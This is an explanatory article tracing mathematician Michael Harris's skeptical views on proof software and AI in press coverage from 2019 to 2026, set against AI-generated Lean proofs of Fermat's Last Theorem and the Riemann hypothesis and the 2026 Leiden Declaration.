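# Michael Harris in press coverage of AI and mathematics, 2019 to 2026

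## Who Harris is, and his 2019 column against "enhancing" a famous proof

Michael Harris is a number theorist and a professor of mathematics at Columbia University. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1977 under Barry Mazur and later held posts at Brandeis University and the Université Paris-Diderot, according to the biography in the Helix Center's *Mechanization of Math* (2019), the programme of a public roundtable he took part in. He works on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking questions about whole-number equations to questions about symmetry and analysis. That work won him the Grand Prix Sophie Germain of the French Academy of Sciences in 2006 and a Clay Research Award, shared with Richard Taylor, in 2007, according to the same biography. He wrote the book *Mathematics without Apologies* and writes Silicon Reckoner, a Substack newsletter on AI and mathematics.

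Since 2019, journalists covering computers and AI in mathematics have repeatedly turned to Harris for a skeptical view, and in June 2026 he and 15 co-authors published the Leiden Declaration on the subject. The record begins with a column he wrote for Quanta Magazine in June 2019, which discusses software that checks proofs and never mentions artificial intelligence.

A *formal proof* is written as steps that each follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed logical rules, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way. A proof in a journal is prose with formulas, and it skips steps that readers who know the field can fill in. *Formalization* means rewriting such a proof as a formal proof. A *proof assistant* is software in which people, or now AI systems, write formal proofs and have them checked. Press reports most often mention Lean, which began at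 Microsoft Research. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics.

Most of the work is in the rewriting. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every step, however trivial, and that a human proof builds on centuries of publications, only a tiny fraction of which has been formalized. By 2019 the best-known success was Thomas Hales and his collaborators' formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes the conjecture as the assertion that the supermarket way of stacking oranges has the highest possible average density.

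Fermat's Last Theorem was a more sought-after result. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles closed it with the help of Taylor, his former student. The proof he published in 1995 was 129 pages long. Ten years later, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it.

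### The column

Harris wrote *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) in answer to two logicians, a set theorist and a theoretical computer scientist. He had heard them in 2017, within a few days of each other and on two continents. Both mentioned ways to enhance Wiles's proof and said their colleagues were surprised that number theorists weren't interested. Harris granted that the suggestions were valid and might someday lead to good questions of their own. But he thought they were largely irrelevant to number theory, and he attributed the surprise to a misunderstanding of what Wiles's proof is.

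He began with the view he was arguing against. For formalists, he explained, a proof is a list of statements that meets three conditions:

1. The statements at the top of the list involve only notions that everyone accepts. Read strictly, this means the axioms of set theory, usually the system ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). Since that is hopeless in practice, the list may also start from theorems that somebody has already proved, such as the case n = 4 of Fermat's theorem, which Fermat settled himself.
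2. Each later statement follows from the ones before it by the rules of logical deduction.
3. The theorem is the last statement on the list.

Harris compared these rules to a constitution. Many steps in Wiles's proof appear not to follow ZFC, which is "potentially scandalous" to someone who takes the constitution seriously. Proof-checking software might remedy this by certifying each step. The computer scientist had looked for pure mathematicians who would welcome such tools and was sincerely disappointed to find so few.

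Harris argued that the disappointment overlooks, first, the simple structure of Wiles's proof. It is a proof by contradiction, which assumes that Fermat was wrong and shows that this would imply the existence of something that cannot exist. The proof only has to consider odd prime exponents p, because every n above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, and a solution for n gives one for its divisor.

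- **(A) A supposed solution.** Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c.
- **(B) An elliptic curve.** In 1985 Gerhard Frey pointed out that these numbers can be rearranged into a new equation, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), with properties that everyone expected to be impossible.
- **(C) A Galois representation.** The curve gives rise to an infinite collection of equations, related to the curve and to each other by precise rules.
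- **(D) A modular form.** To that collection there should correspond a function that generalizes the sine and cosine of trigonometry to two dimensions.
- **(E) A form that cannot exist.** Ken Ribet, confirming a suggestion of Jean-Pierre Serre, showed that this function would imply a second modular form, with the labels "weight 2" and "level 2". There are none (strictly, none of the type that number theorists call cusp forms).

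So there is no (D), and therefore no (C), (B) or (A). In 1985 number theorists already understood how to get from (A) to (C), and Ribet soon showed how to get from (D) to (E). The remaining link, between (C) and (D), was the modularity conjecture, which went back to work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s. Most experts believed the conjecture but thought a proof was out of reach. Wiles spent seven years working on it.

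Harris then noted that Wiles had proved only a little more of the modularity conjecture than he needed for Fermat. Within months, leading number theorists were working to supersede his paper, and a few years later Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor proved the full conjecture. Harris concluded that anyone who wanted to verify just the published link between (C) and (D) was "setting their sights too low".

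His main example comes from the fall of 2016, when ten mathematicians met at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and proved a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms in a new setting. They had come to Wiles's proof by different routes. Harris said that if they had been asked to write it out as a chain of deductions, they would have produced ten versions, each resembling (A) to (E) but much more detailed. Each mathematician would leave out some details but still call their own version Wiles's proof, and all would be right. A philosopher who treats the published text as an approximation to one ideal formal proof has no obvious way to say what the ten versions have in common.

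In support, Harris cited the late Michael Atiyah, who considered a proof "an ultimate check" but not the primary thing. Harris concluded that the published proof opens a dialogue rather than being a self-contained artifact, and that this dialogue is "too elusive and alive to be limited by foundational constraints" from outside the subject.

### The replies, and the Paris debate

Lean users were discussing the column within hours in a Zulip thread, archived as *quanta article* (2019). Johan Commelin quoted the column's closing lines and, addressing Harris by name, asked "can't we have both?", meaning the certified artifact and the open-ended dialogue. Harris did not answer in the thread.

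Commelin had found the weak point in Harris's argument. Harris gives good reasons to think that a formal version is not what number theorists want from Wiles's proof, but almost none to think that it would get in the way of what they do want. The ten mathematicians at Princeton could have gone on writing ten versions even if an eleventh, machine-checked one existed. The argument needs the further premise that formal proof would become a requirement. That premise is not in the column, although people were discussing the idea at the time. The programme for the Helix Center roundtable in October 2019 noted that some mathematicians wanted future proofs written in computer-readable code, and Harris later gave a talk titled *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*.

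Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and the best-known advocate of Lean among mathematicians, replied about an hour after Commelin. He had asked many number theorists, including Taylor, whether they would like to see a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and all were "completely indifferent". He had also asked many, including Wiles, whether they understood all of the existing proof, and all said no.

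Buzzard's first finding matches what Harris had described, but his second is awkward for Harris. If nobody claims to understand the whole proof, confidence in it depends on many people each vouching for a part, and it is fair to ask who has vouched for the details that each of the ten versions leaves out. Harris could answer that mathematics has always worked this way, with little harm. That answer is reasonable, but it concerns reliability, which his column had treated as beside the point.

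In the same message Buzzard advertised "a big bout" in Paris on June 20, with Harris "representing old skool mathematics" and himself and Patrick Massot representing Lean. The two Lean advocates were less united than the billing suggested. That March, after Marianne Freiberger reported Buzzard's case in *Pure maths in crisis?* (2019), Massot warned other Lean users in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2019) that insisting on a "crisis" would make ordinary mathematicians see them as crackpots.

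Nobody recorded the debate, so this account comes from Buzzard's post to the Zulip Chat Archive the next morning. He wrote that he gave his "usual paranoid spiel" about gaps in the literature, and a historian in the audience objected that mathematics had always had them. They discussed whether anyone could measure if the problem was getting worse, which is hard because the size of a gap changes as new techniques arrive. Massot showed Lean to a room of philosophers and argued that the discipline of using it makes proofs better. Buzzard wrote that Harris took the opposite extreme, arguing that his own papers were just stories or dialogues and that "he was not claiming to prove anything".

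That last phrase may overstate Harris's view. In the column he had quoted with approval a description of proof as the ultimate check, and he never suggested that Wiles had not proved the theorem. He may have gone further in person, to provoke, or his opponent may have sharpened the point when summarizing it. When Vice ran the headline "Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong" that September, an unsigned comment on the Helix Center's page, evidently by Buzzard himself, complained that the quotation was out of context and came from remarks about the Paris discussion.

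At the October roundtable, Harris turned to a subject where formal checking matters less. Buzzard, who was watching the video, reported in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Mechanization Roundtable* (2019) that Harris had imagined people explaining the Langlands program to computers and the computers replying that they were not interested. The joke raises a serious question that the programme stated directly, whether mathematics is a means to an end that a machine could also reach or a practice that people value for itself.

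### The Fermat formalization in 2026

When Harris wrote, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was still a long way off. In a conference talk that September, *What makes a mathematician tick?*, Buzzard (2019) saw no real obstruction but expected the work to take "many person-decades". In June 2023 a Lean user said they had suggested to the mathematician Terence Tao that two weeks would be enough, and another user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) replied with a laughing emoji. Buzzard began a community project in 2024 with a British research grant of £1 million over five years. He promised the funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

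On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed the formalization, producing a full proof in Lean in 11 days. The company's technical companion, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, dates the run to August 7–17 and counts 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents coordinated their work on Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia, Harris's university, had helped build (DAPLab, 2026).

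Buzzard reported in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that he had compiled the code himself and that it checks out. That check relies on Lean, a program that can itself have faults. In the same week, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 let a short, bogus proof of the theorem pass as correct. Lean's developers have since patched the bug. Claude's proof had also passed two independent external checkers, the usual protection against a fault in any one program.

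The finished proof supports much of the column. It follows Harris's outline from (A) to (E) in much more detail, going from a Frey curve to its Galois representation, then to Wiles's argument for modularity, and finally to Ribet's theorem, which reduces the problem to level 2 and weight 2, where there are no nonzero cusp forms. The deep results that Claude had to formalize include a theorem of Mazur, Harris's doctoral adviser. Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, whereas Buzzard's team has been formalizing a more modern proof, so there are already two versions among the formalizers alone. Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat requires, the modest target that Harris had said was too low.

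Buzzard wrote on Xena that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had been 99.9 percent sure of the proof beforehand, and most number theorists had been entirely sure. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that the work had "hardly caused a stir". Harris's claim that Wiles's proof did not need enhancing for the sake of number theory therefore still stands.

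The wider suggestion, that formal checking is alien to what mathematicians do, has held up less well. Buzzard was excited by the news mainly because of what it could mean for other research. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can soon check new work as people write it and flag papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but nowhere proved in full. He said he wants to see this done in the Langlands program, Harris's own field. Wiles's proof was an easy case for Harris to defend because the strongest people in the subject had reworked it almost at once, a level of scrutiny most papers never get.

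The two sides are also now close to Commelin's "both". Anthropic wrote that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophy paper that places Harris's column in a tradition going back to George Pólya, ranks formal correctness below the other goals of proof but does not dismiss it. Paulson, Schleicher and colleagues proposed proof assistants as a way to reconcile precision with intuition.

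Buzzard's project continues. Claude's code is not yet ready to go into Mathlib, and he still has to add the basic objects of modern number theory to the library. He also promised his funder a document that lets people explore the modern proof. This is perhaps his most important promise, and he doubts that Anthropic will write the document for him.

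## Quoted as the doubter, 2020 to 2023

A year after the Paris debate, Harris and Buzzard both appeared in *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, a feature by the science journalist Stephen Ornes that Quanta Magazine published on August 27, 2020. Unlike Harris's own column, it was about artificial intelligence. John Horgan in Scientific American and Siobhan Roberts in the New York Times later turned to Harris for similar stories. Over those three years, the objections that reporters took from him shifted from whether mathematicians need the software to who pays for it.

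### Quanta Magazine, August 2020

Ornes began with a 1970s prediction, attributed to the logician Paul Cohen, that computers would someday replace mathematicians. He then described two kinds of software. An automated theorem prover takes a conjecture and searches for a proof by itself, usually by brute force, and nobody can follow its output. A proof assistant needs a person to guide it. The new work he reported came from groups trying to combine the two and add machine learning, with modest results. Josef Urban's group in Prague used a neural network that proposed more than 50,000 formulas, but tens of thousands were duplicates. At Google, Christian Szegedy's group let a language model generate and prove theorems freely, and about 13 percent of its conjectures were both provable and new.

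Harris is the first skeptical mathematician quoted. He discussed the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in the 1970s using a computer to work through more cases than people could check by hand. "Mathematicians have been arguing ever since whether or not it's a proof," Harris said. He also complained that by the time he had recast a question in a form the software could take, he would have solved it himself.

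Buzzard gave another explanation for his colleagues' indifference. He said that computers had done amazing calculations but "they have never solved a hard problem on their own", and that mathematicians would not adopt the technology until computers did. He thought that perhaps mathematicians should adopt it anyway. Thomas Hales gave one reason they should. He and his student found hundreds of errors in their proof of the Kepler conjecture when they checked it by computer.

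Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, made the strongest predictions. He could imagine journals refusing any paper that had not passed an automatic checker, and he expected computers to out-reason mathematicians by 2099. He predicted a golden age before then, in which people did the fun parts and computers the boring parts, but he thought it would last "a very short time" because the machines would learn to prompt themselves. The article's final paragraph opens with "Harris disagrees". Harris did not think that provers were necessary, or that they would inevitably make human mathematicians obsolete. Ornes also reported his view that a synthetic intuition, if anyone managed to program one, would not rival the human kind. The article ends with a quotation from Harris, "Even if computers understand, they don't understand in a human way."

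That arrangement gives Harris the last word and presents him as Gowers's opposite, which is only partly right, because Gowers was predicting what computers would be able to do and Harris's closing sentence is about how they would do it. Both could be correct. They disagreed over Gowers's automatic checker, because it gave a reason to think that formal proof might become a requirement, which Harris's 2019 column had lacked. Five months later, in the abstract of his January 2021 talk, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*, Harris asked whether machine verification will become obligatory, "as some colleagues are already cheerfully predicting". The abstract's epigraph is Cohen's prophecy again, as told by the mathematician Reuben Hersh, whom it had "enraged".

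### Urquhart's objection

In December 2021 someone posted Ornes's article to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list and asked for comments. The logician Alasdair Urquhart (2021) replied the next day in *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*. He recommended the article as a good overview but called some of the assertions by "anti-computer people" ridiculous, giving two examples, both from Harris.

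Urquhart quoted the first, the remark about solving the problem before rephrasing it, but gave no argument. He did give one about the four-color theorem, where he thought that discussions of computer proofs tend to confuse the high-level reasons for expecting a method to work with the detailed verification. Appel and Haken's method has two parts. *Discharging* shows that any counterexample must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a finite list. *Reducibility* shows that no arrangement on the list can occur in a smallest possible counterexample, so no counterexample exists. Urquhart pointed to probabilistic arguments, set out in a book by Saaty and Kainen, that such an attack was overwhelmingly likely to succeed. Someone still had to check the details, and he didn't find it surprising that this required a computer.

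This is a good answer to anyone who regards the proof as an inexplicable accident. It is a weaker reply to Harris, who said that mathematicians argue about the matter, as they have. Ornes's own article contains a stronger reply, many paragraphs below the quotation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research Cambridge, formalized the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. After that it was hard to doubt that the theorem had a proof, but people could still ask whether a proof that nobody can read through gives mathematicians what they want from one. Harris's "ever since" does not distinguish between the two disputes.

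### Horgan in Scientific American

Horgan's opinion column in Scientific American, *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, most likely dates from 2022. He called it recent when he posted an updated version on his own site on July 4, 2023. The original covers the decade since a 2012 proof, and it lacks the remark he added in the update about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

The column was about a possible "replication crisis" in mathematics. Anthony Bordg, a mathematician at Cambridge, worried that his colleagues sometimes accept a proof because they trust its author and methods, without checking each step. Horgan's example was Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Specialists still disagreed about the proof after ten years. Bordg hoped that proof assistants would help.

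Horgan contrasted Harris with the mathematicians who welcome these developments, but called him "ambivalent" and added that Harris did not object to mechanization as such. In an article for the French magazine Pour la Science, Harris had pointed out that mathematicians have used devices such as the abacus for millennia. His concern was the purpose of mathematics, which he described as "a free, creative activity". He feared that tools such as Lean would encourage a "stunted vision" of it as an economic product rather than "a way of being human".

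Of the three journalists, Horgan gave the fairest picture of Harris's position, and he also noticed a change in it. As the software improves, the complaint about rephrasing questions gets weaker, but the fear of a stunted vision gets stronger, because a tool that produces theorems easily makes it easier to see them as goods. Bordg doesn't contradict any of this, since he was talking about reliability, and someone can want proofs checked and still dislike the idea of mathematics as a product.

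Money also comes up in this coverage, mostly in Horgan's writing. He himself wrote that funders such as Google and the National Security Agency value mathematics mainly for its applications. He quoted Harris there as saying only that mathematics is indispensable for engineering, record keeping and the like.

Horgan was gloomier than Harris about the outcome. He wrote that what mathematicians want "might be moot", because powerful interests would replace mathematicians if machines could do the work. In the update, Horgan (2023) changed this to "are moot" and said it seemed pretty clear that machines were already replacing human mathematicians. That was wrong in July 2023. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point two years later, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which were puzzles with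 known answers.

### The New York Times, July 2023

Two days before Horgan's update, the Times ran Roberts's article "A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too", which covered a wide range of opinion. According to the summary in Eponymous Pickle's *AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too?* (2023), Szegedy, who had by then left Google, predicted that by 2026 computers would match or surpass human mathematicians at solving problems. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought that AI gadgets could help mathematicians.

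Roberts introduced Harris as one of several mathematicians with "varying levels of concern". The passage about him, reproduced in beSpacific's *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*, draws on Silicon Reckoner. Harris worried that the goals and values of research mathematics might conflict with those of the technology and defense industries. His example was a workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning at the National Academies of Sciences, where one speaker represented Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for the military and intelligence agencies. He lamented that the workshop had included so little discussion of the larger implications for mathematical research, when a "very lively conversation" about AI was going on "pretty much everywhere except mathematics". The passage contains nothing about whether the software is useful or how computers understand.

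The National Science Foundation sponsored the workshop, a public event held on June 12–14, 2023, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). The workshop's agenda makes the example look less damning. The National Academies (2023) listed the speaker, Stella Biderman, under both Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI, a group known for releasing open language models. Her subject was "Concentration of Machine Learning Capabilities and Open Source Options". The contractor's representative was there to discuss a few companies controlling the technology, which is close to Harris's own worry, but readers of the Times passage could not have known that.

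Another speaker, Kontorovich, raised the question of understanding. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, based on his lecture there, he imagined a nightmare in which an AI produces a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the Riemann hypothesis.

Harris's later account is narrower than the complaint in the Times and criticizes his own profession's lack of curiosity about where its new tools came from. In Silicon Reckoner's *This year's NASEM meeting*, from July 2026, he recalled devoting most of five posts to grading the 2023 talks on context, access, externalities, democracy and "cluefulness". By context he meant attention to the deep motives of governments and corporations. He graded the mathematicians poorly on every count but found the computer scientists thoroughly aware that the technology had not arisen by itself.

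Roberts had a second source on that point, Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney who had worked with Google's AI lab DeepMind. He also spoke at the National Academies, and urged mathematicians and computer scientists to take more part in such conversations. He opened a different workshop, in Los Angeles, with a line adapted from George Orwell's 1945 essay on the atom bomb, saying that considering how profoundly it might affect everyone within five years, "deep learning has not roused as much discussion as might have been expected". Williamson was making the same complaint as Harris, even though he had worked with the industry Harris criticized. Three years later Williamson still considered himself one of the more AI-excited people in the field, yet he told Scientific American for *The summer AI ate math* that he would press a button to make AI go away, because "it's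 all happening too fast".

### What the autumn of 2026 does to the quoted claims

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October the company released hundreds more results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and those points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper.

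Harris's remark about rephrasing is the easiest of his 2020 claims to test. It was a fair description of proof assistants then, at least for someone in the Langlands program, whose basic objects nobody had yet put into Lean. It is no longer a reason to avoid them, because a mathematician can now ask a model a question in ordinary prose and have the model translate it into Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

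Harris was also wrong that a synthetic intuition would not rival the human one, if intuition means a sense of which ideas will lead to a proof. AI has since solved problems on which the best mathematicians had failed for decades. Konstantin Kakaes judged in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. That makes it weaker evidence against Harris, but the other results are enough. In fairness to Harris, people much more optimistic about AI also missed how fast this would go. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

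Provers were not necessary for Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists already believed for good reasons, but they were for the Riemann hypothesis. An expert who had read Alpöge's outline told Kakaes that it "reads like it was written by an insane person." The Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. On the same day, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, Torres notes, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and mathematicians were still working through it when the machine-checked proof already had its certificate. Harris's claim was about proofs written by people, and AI created much of the need for provers.

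The same episode bears on the four-color remark. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves the exact statement already in Mathlib, and they had run it through several independently written checkers. Nobody needed decades of argument about whether a computer proof can establish a theorem, and Harris's side has lost that half of the old dispute.

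The other half is open. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own checks, which found no errors, then began writing an account that people could read. After two days his draft was 265 pages long. It reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proved none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for the rest.

The strangeness of the text doesn't prove that computers "don't understand in a human way", because a human genius can write a strange text too. Ornes's own article also included evidence on the other side. Simon DeDeo and Scott Viteri had compared dozens of machine-generated proofs with famous human ones and found their network structure remarkably similar, although these proofs were written in Coq, in a form that people can follow. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the Riemann argument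 draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it is at least built from human mathematics. People are also learning to explain it. On December 1, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Tao had proposed almost exactly this test earlier in the year, in The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'*, when he said that what counts is whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions. Even if mathematicians come to understand this proof fully, Harris's sentence could still be true of the machine that found it. No theorem, however hard, would refute the sentence, so it is safe to say but a weak ground for disagreeing with Gowers.

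Gowers's date of "by 2099" still holds literally, since it allows for 2026, but it was a poor guide to the pace. Szegedy's forecast of 2026 came much closer. Gowers was right about the order of events. The golden age of shared labor looks short, whether or not it is over, because models were solving contest puzzles in July 2025 and solved a Millennium problem 14 months later.

Buzzard's statement that computers had never solved a hard problem on their own was true when he made it but is now out of date. His colleagues also started trying AI sooner than he predicted. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians who had dismissed the models began trying them after the 2025 Olympiad, before AI had settled any famous open question. The magazine also reported that by November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI.

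Horgan's and Roberts's accounts of Harris's views are harder to test against theorems because they contain no forecast about AI's capability. After Navier–Stokes, Tang and Zhao interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians for *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching* (2026) and found them split over the question Horgan had taken from Harris. Ahsan Khan said that if someone can give you the equations of general relativity, it doesn't matter whether they came from Einstein or ChatGPT. Melanie Matchett Wood wanted AI to increase human understanding, not replace it. Tomer Schlank said that the companies' profit motive conflicts with the pursuit of knowledge, which is nearly what Harris had written in 2023.

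Harris's complaint that mathematicians were not discussing any of this is out of date. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published an open letter against AI companies' use of unsolved problems to test their models (Tsingos, 2026, *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*). But the field is no less dependent on those companies. That summer Buzzard wrote, in a post that Harris quoted in Silicon Reckoner, that any doctoral student in mathematics who was not paying $200 a month for the best models was crazy. He had learned that Harvard was already giving its mathematicians one of them free.

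## Spokesman for a declaration, June to August 2026

Harris spoke only for himself in the coverage up to 2023. On June 2, 2026, he and 15 co-authors published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, and from then on reporters also quoted him as one of its spokesmen. Thousands of people signed the declaration, including some who disagree with him about proof software.

### From a pub to 16 authors

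The idea for the declaration came up in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's Cursor. Harris was there with Ursula Martin, a mathematician and computer scientist at Oxford, and Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University. They decided to organize a workshop at the next conference they would all attend, and to draft a document with a wider group. About 60 people from 10 countries attended that conference, Mechanization and Mathematical Research, at Leiden's Lorentz Center in September 2025. Harris helped start the project before then, but the history on the declaration's website begins with the Leiden conference.

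Sixteen participants spent the next eight months on the text. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, guided the drafting and looked for points they already agreed on. In his June 2, 2026, announcement on Silicon Reckoner, Harris described the authors' relations to AI as "extremely varied". One of them, Jarod Alper, had a secondary affiliation with Google DeepMind. In Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ochigame said that the group debated every point and published only when it had full consensus, a process that "tested everyone's patience". All 16 therefore accepted every sentence, and no sentence can be read as Harris's personal opinion.

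### What the declaration contains

The Leiden Declaration (2026) sets out five values of mathematical research and five threats to them:

1. **Proof.** A proof gives the highest degree of certainty and also explains why a result is true. AI can produce plausible arguments that are wrong and hard to tell from real proofs. Formalization doesn't fully remove the danger, because the formal version may not express what the mathematician meant.
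2. **Attribution.** Specific people take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and developers built many of them on data obtained by exploiting licenses or violating copyright.
3. **Openness.** In principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow an argument. If institutions start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, people who lack access to it, or who refuse to use it, will lose out.
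4. **Evaluation.** Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", before that judgment can take place, and present success on particular problems as a measure of general reasoning.
5. **Autonomy.** Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up understanding as they work. Companies may steer them toward problems that suit the machines, and some of that understanding may be lost for good.

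The authors also mention wider harms, namely warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. They do not discuss human extinction.

Most of the recommendations are practical. Mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, search for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, take full responsibility for its correctness, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary. Professional societies should insist on peer review, support research laboratories that are independent of industry, and provide legal help to members who work with companies. Societies should also prepare to step in when someone claims a major result "using unconventional means", which fairly describes what happened with the Riemann hypothesis five months later. Governments should regulate the industry, pay for public computing, and, under the heading "Don't believe the hype", consult experts instead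 of relying on press releases. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards and let their employees speak openly about company policy.

### The unit distance result

Two weeks earlier, on May 20, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane.

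Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most specialists believed him. The model showed that, for some fixed positive δ, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n.

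It did so by changing the number system. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model instead used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, which produce grids in more and more dimensions. These systems contain very many elements whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding such an element to a grid point gives a new point that is still one unit away after the grid is projected onto a plane, and there are enough of these pairs to beat Erdős's grid.

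Nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers, checked the proof and simplified it. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues get a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ from the simplified proof. One of them, Will Sawin, has since raised it to 0.014.

The announcement only partly fits what the declaration's authors were complaining about. OpenAI released the proof with the outside mathematicians' paper, not just a press release. But it said only that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", not how the model had done on the others. It also argued that the same abilities would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, which is the kind of inference from mathematics to general reasoning that the authors object to. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* noted that on the day of the announcement,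 news outlets reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Harris in the June coverage

Siobhan Roberts, who had quoted Harris in 2023, interviewed him with Martin and Ochigame for "As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution", which the New York Times published on the day of the declaration. Harris spoke of recovering "control of the narrative" and described mathematics as a gift economy, in which people give their work away instead of selling it. In a passage that highplainsdem (2026) copied to the forum Democratic Underground, he said that much of the excitement was "artificially generated by the corporations". He wanted mathematicians to have the last word on what is mathematically exciting.

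Martin was milder, saying that the declaration aimed to "frame the conversation about future directions" and calling the technology extraordinary. Ochigame focused on the companies' secrecy. His complaint is the easiest of the three to act on, because a company can publish its methods and failures. Only Harris questioned the companies' motives, as he had in 2023.

Harris's remark about artificial excitement is only partly right. OpenAI promoted the result and chose which mathematicians to quote. But Noga Alon of Princeton, a leading expert on such problems, called the solution "an outstanding achievement" in the outside group's paper, and Gowers called it a milestone. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. By Harris's own standard, mathematicians had a say, and several were excited.

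Harris is also often cited as saying that companies use mathematics to impress investors. The remark comes from an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Harris described "a competition to the death" among the main labs, which were using mathematics "to attract investment so that each of them will be left standing". His claim that the companies are fighting for survival is somewhat stronger than the paraphrase. The timing supports it, since AFP reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic were also moving toward stock listings. But we can't tell from the timing how much the wish for investment mattered compared with other reasons for working on mathematics, such as the ease of checking answers.

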